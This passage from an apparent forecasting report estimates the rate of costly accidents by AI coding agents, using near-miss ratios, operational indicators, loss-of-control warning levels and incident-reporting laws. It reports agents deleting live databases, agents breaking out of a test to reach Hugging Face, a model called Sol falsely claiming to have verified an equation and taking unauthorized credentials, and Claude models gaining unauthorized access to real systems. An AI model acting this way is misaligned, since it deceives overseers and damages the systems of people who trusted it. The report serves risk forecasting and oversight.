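Near misses are far more common than costly accidents, so a change in their number should be visible sooner. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the insurer Travelers, published the best-known version of this idea, the accident triangle, in 1931. For every accident with a major injury, he counted 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. He argued that all three kinds had similar causes, so preventing the less serious accidents would also prevent the major ones.

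Breakdowns also formed a triangle in the coding-agent sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. For every breakdown with damage that was hard to reverse, there were about 120 with easily reversed damage and 1,300 with no damage beyond wasted effort and lost trust. If that ratio were fixed, halving the number of breakdowns would halve the serious damage.

Heinrich's critics, including the safety engineer Fred Manuele, object that nobody can check his original records and that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, is a standard example. BP had treated a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe. But the explosion happened after workers overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, and measures that prevent slips and falls do not prevent that error.

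The same objection applies to most agent breakdowns. An agent that misunderstands how a button should look wastes a developer's time, but fixing that problem won't protect a database. Minor incidents can therefore decline without serious ones declining as much, as may have happened in Tang and colleagues' data.

A near miss is a good predictor of losses when it differs from a loss only in the last step. If an agent deletes a live database and a backup restores it before anyone notices, the wrong command and excessive permissions are the same as in a costly accident. When backups fail 20% of the time, there should be four such near misses for each permanent loss.

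The number of near misses can be misleading if safeguards change. Suppose agents wrongly delete 100 live databases a year and backups fail in 20 cases, leaving 80 near misses and 20 losses. If companies improve their backups so that only five fail, near misses rise to 95 even though losses fall to five. Forecasters therefore need the total number of wrong deletions and the share that companies recovered.

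### Indicators from ordinary use

Some of the most useful indicators describe how companies run agents. The ranking below gives most weight to an indicator's reliability, then to its speed and resistance to manipulation. It assumes that companies or providers publish the figures regularly, which few do now.

| Rank | Indicator | Speed | Reliability | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irreversible actions without approval | Days | High, because the action comes just before the loss | Moderate, because a company can count a careless click as approval |
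| 2 | Agents' credentials for live systems | Weeks | High, because most large losses require access | Low if auditors can check access records |
| 3 | Time to detect and recover from failures | Months | Good for severity, poor for frequency | Moderate, because drills are easier than real failures |
| 4 | Loss-of-control warning level | Months | Low for ordinary accidents | High, because the criteria require judgment |

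The top two observations are inputs to the loss rate, so a forecaster can use them without guessing a likelihood ratio. If agents' credentials allow mistaken destructive commands twice as often and nothing else changes, permanent losses double. Better models could offset this increase for a while by making fewer mistakes, so forecasters should track access separately from test scores.

Irreversible actions are the first thing to watch because they reflect both what agents can access and what they do. Anthropic's published percentages do not show how many irreversible actions had neither a safeguard nor a human involved. Publishing that number would be the most useful step, and mistaken emails should be counted separately from deleted backups.

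Faster recovery mainly reduces severity. If each loss is proportional to recovery time, halving recovery time for every failure halves each loss. Under the Pareto rule with an index of 0.85, this would reduce the number of losses above any high threshold by about 45%. Detection can be slow even at a leading AI company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the breach happened during a test and that OpenAI learned of it a week later.

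The warning levels come from the Institute for Security and Technology. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven signs that people are losing control of an AI system, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorized acquisition of resources. At level 0, nobody has observed any of these signs. At level 1 they appear only in research, at level 2 in isolated cases of real use, and at level 3 in consistent patterns across different uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents and measurable harm, and at level 5 people can no longer correct the systems.

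The scale gives no figures for how many incidents separate isolated cases from consistent patterns or widespread ones, so observers must use their own judgment, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. In OpenAI's internal examples, Sol claimed to have verified an equation when it had not, and in another session it took credentials nobody had authorized it to use. One criterion for level 3 is two or more signs in the same system, so an observer could assign that level even if no costly loss had occurred. An agent could also delete a $100 million database through a simple naming error without showing any of the seven signs. A higher level should therefore raise a forecast of deliberate overreach more than a forecast of accidents.

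Insurance prices may eventually combine many of these signals, but insurers do not yet have enough claims for a price change to say much.

### What mandatory reporting would add

Compulsory reports could reveal accidents that companies now keep private, but current laws cover only some of them.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property. This requirement was to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, an ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

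The EU AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. It covers serious harm to property, so a very expensive agent accident is more likely to be reported this way. But the model's provider may never hear that a customer's agent destroyed a database.

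California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It requires developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents mainly involve deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, or models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. Financial damage counts as catastrophic only above $1 billion, so a deletion that caused $100 million in damage and injured nobody would normally not qualify. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of the reports without identifying the companies.

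Neither law alone would let anyone calculate a failure rate, because neither requires companies to publish how many agent sessions they run. The reports could still settle disputes about causes. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give investigators access on request. Voluntary databases usually lack this information because it can be sensitive. In the case of the Swedish television season, a command log might show within minutes whether an agent or a person deleted the files.

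Counts will probably jump when mandatory reporting begins, even if agents become no more dangerous. Suppose there are 40 reportable accidents a year and 10 become public. If a new law makes 80% of the 40 public, the count rises to 32. If companies also search their records and report 20 older cases, it reaches 52, more than five times the previous figure.

Searching old records can matter a great deal to the forecast because it can add incidents to the public record. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic reviewed its own test transcripts. It found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems, and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

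Forecasters can limit this distortion by sorting incidents by the date they happened and waiting for a second year of reports before estimating a trend. They can still use the first year's reports to correct the estimated number of incidents. If those reports show that companies had concealed far more than three-quarters of accidents above $1 million, the forecast for 2027 was too low from the start.

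### Thresholds for revising the forecast

The most direct evidence would be accidents with a documented loss above $1 million. The forecast started from a rate of 0.5 a year at 2026 levels of use, based on half an event in one year. If use triples, the first half of 2027 counts as 1.5 years of exposure, and three documented accidents in those six months would raise the estimated rate to 3.5 / 2.5 = 1.4 a year. The whole of 2027 would count as 3 years, and no accidents in that time would lower the rate to 0.5 / 4, or about 0.13.

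The other thresholds in the table are based on judgment. They are large enough that ordinary monthly variation should seldom reach them, and each applies only if the other conditions stay the same.

| Indicator | Threshold | Direction of revision |
|---|---|---|
| Documented accidents above $1 million with no attacker | Three in the first half of 2027 | Up, nearly tripling the estimate based on documented incidents |
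| Documented accidents above $1 million with no attacker | None in 2027 | Down, to a quarter of that estimate |
| Severe destructive actions in simulated use | Rate doubles in a widely used model | Slightly up |
| Sandbox violations | Tenfold fall, confirmed in real traffic | Down |
| Sandbox violations | Tenfold fall only in tests the model may recognize | Slightly down |
| Wrong deletions of live data, including those undone | Rate per session doubles | Up, roughly in proportion |
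| Irreversible actions without approval | Rate per session doubles | Up, roughly in proportion |
| Sessions with credentials for live systems | Share doubles | Up, roughly in proportion |
| Recovery time | Halves across most companies | Down by about 45% for large losses |
| Loss-of-control warning level | Reaches level 4, with documented financial harm | Up, mainly for deliberate overreach |
| Mandatory incident reports | Count jumps in the first year | No change to the trend; correct the level for accidents previously hidden |
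| Mandatory incident reports | Rate per session rises by half in the second year | Up |
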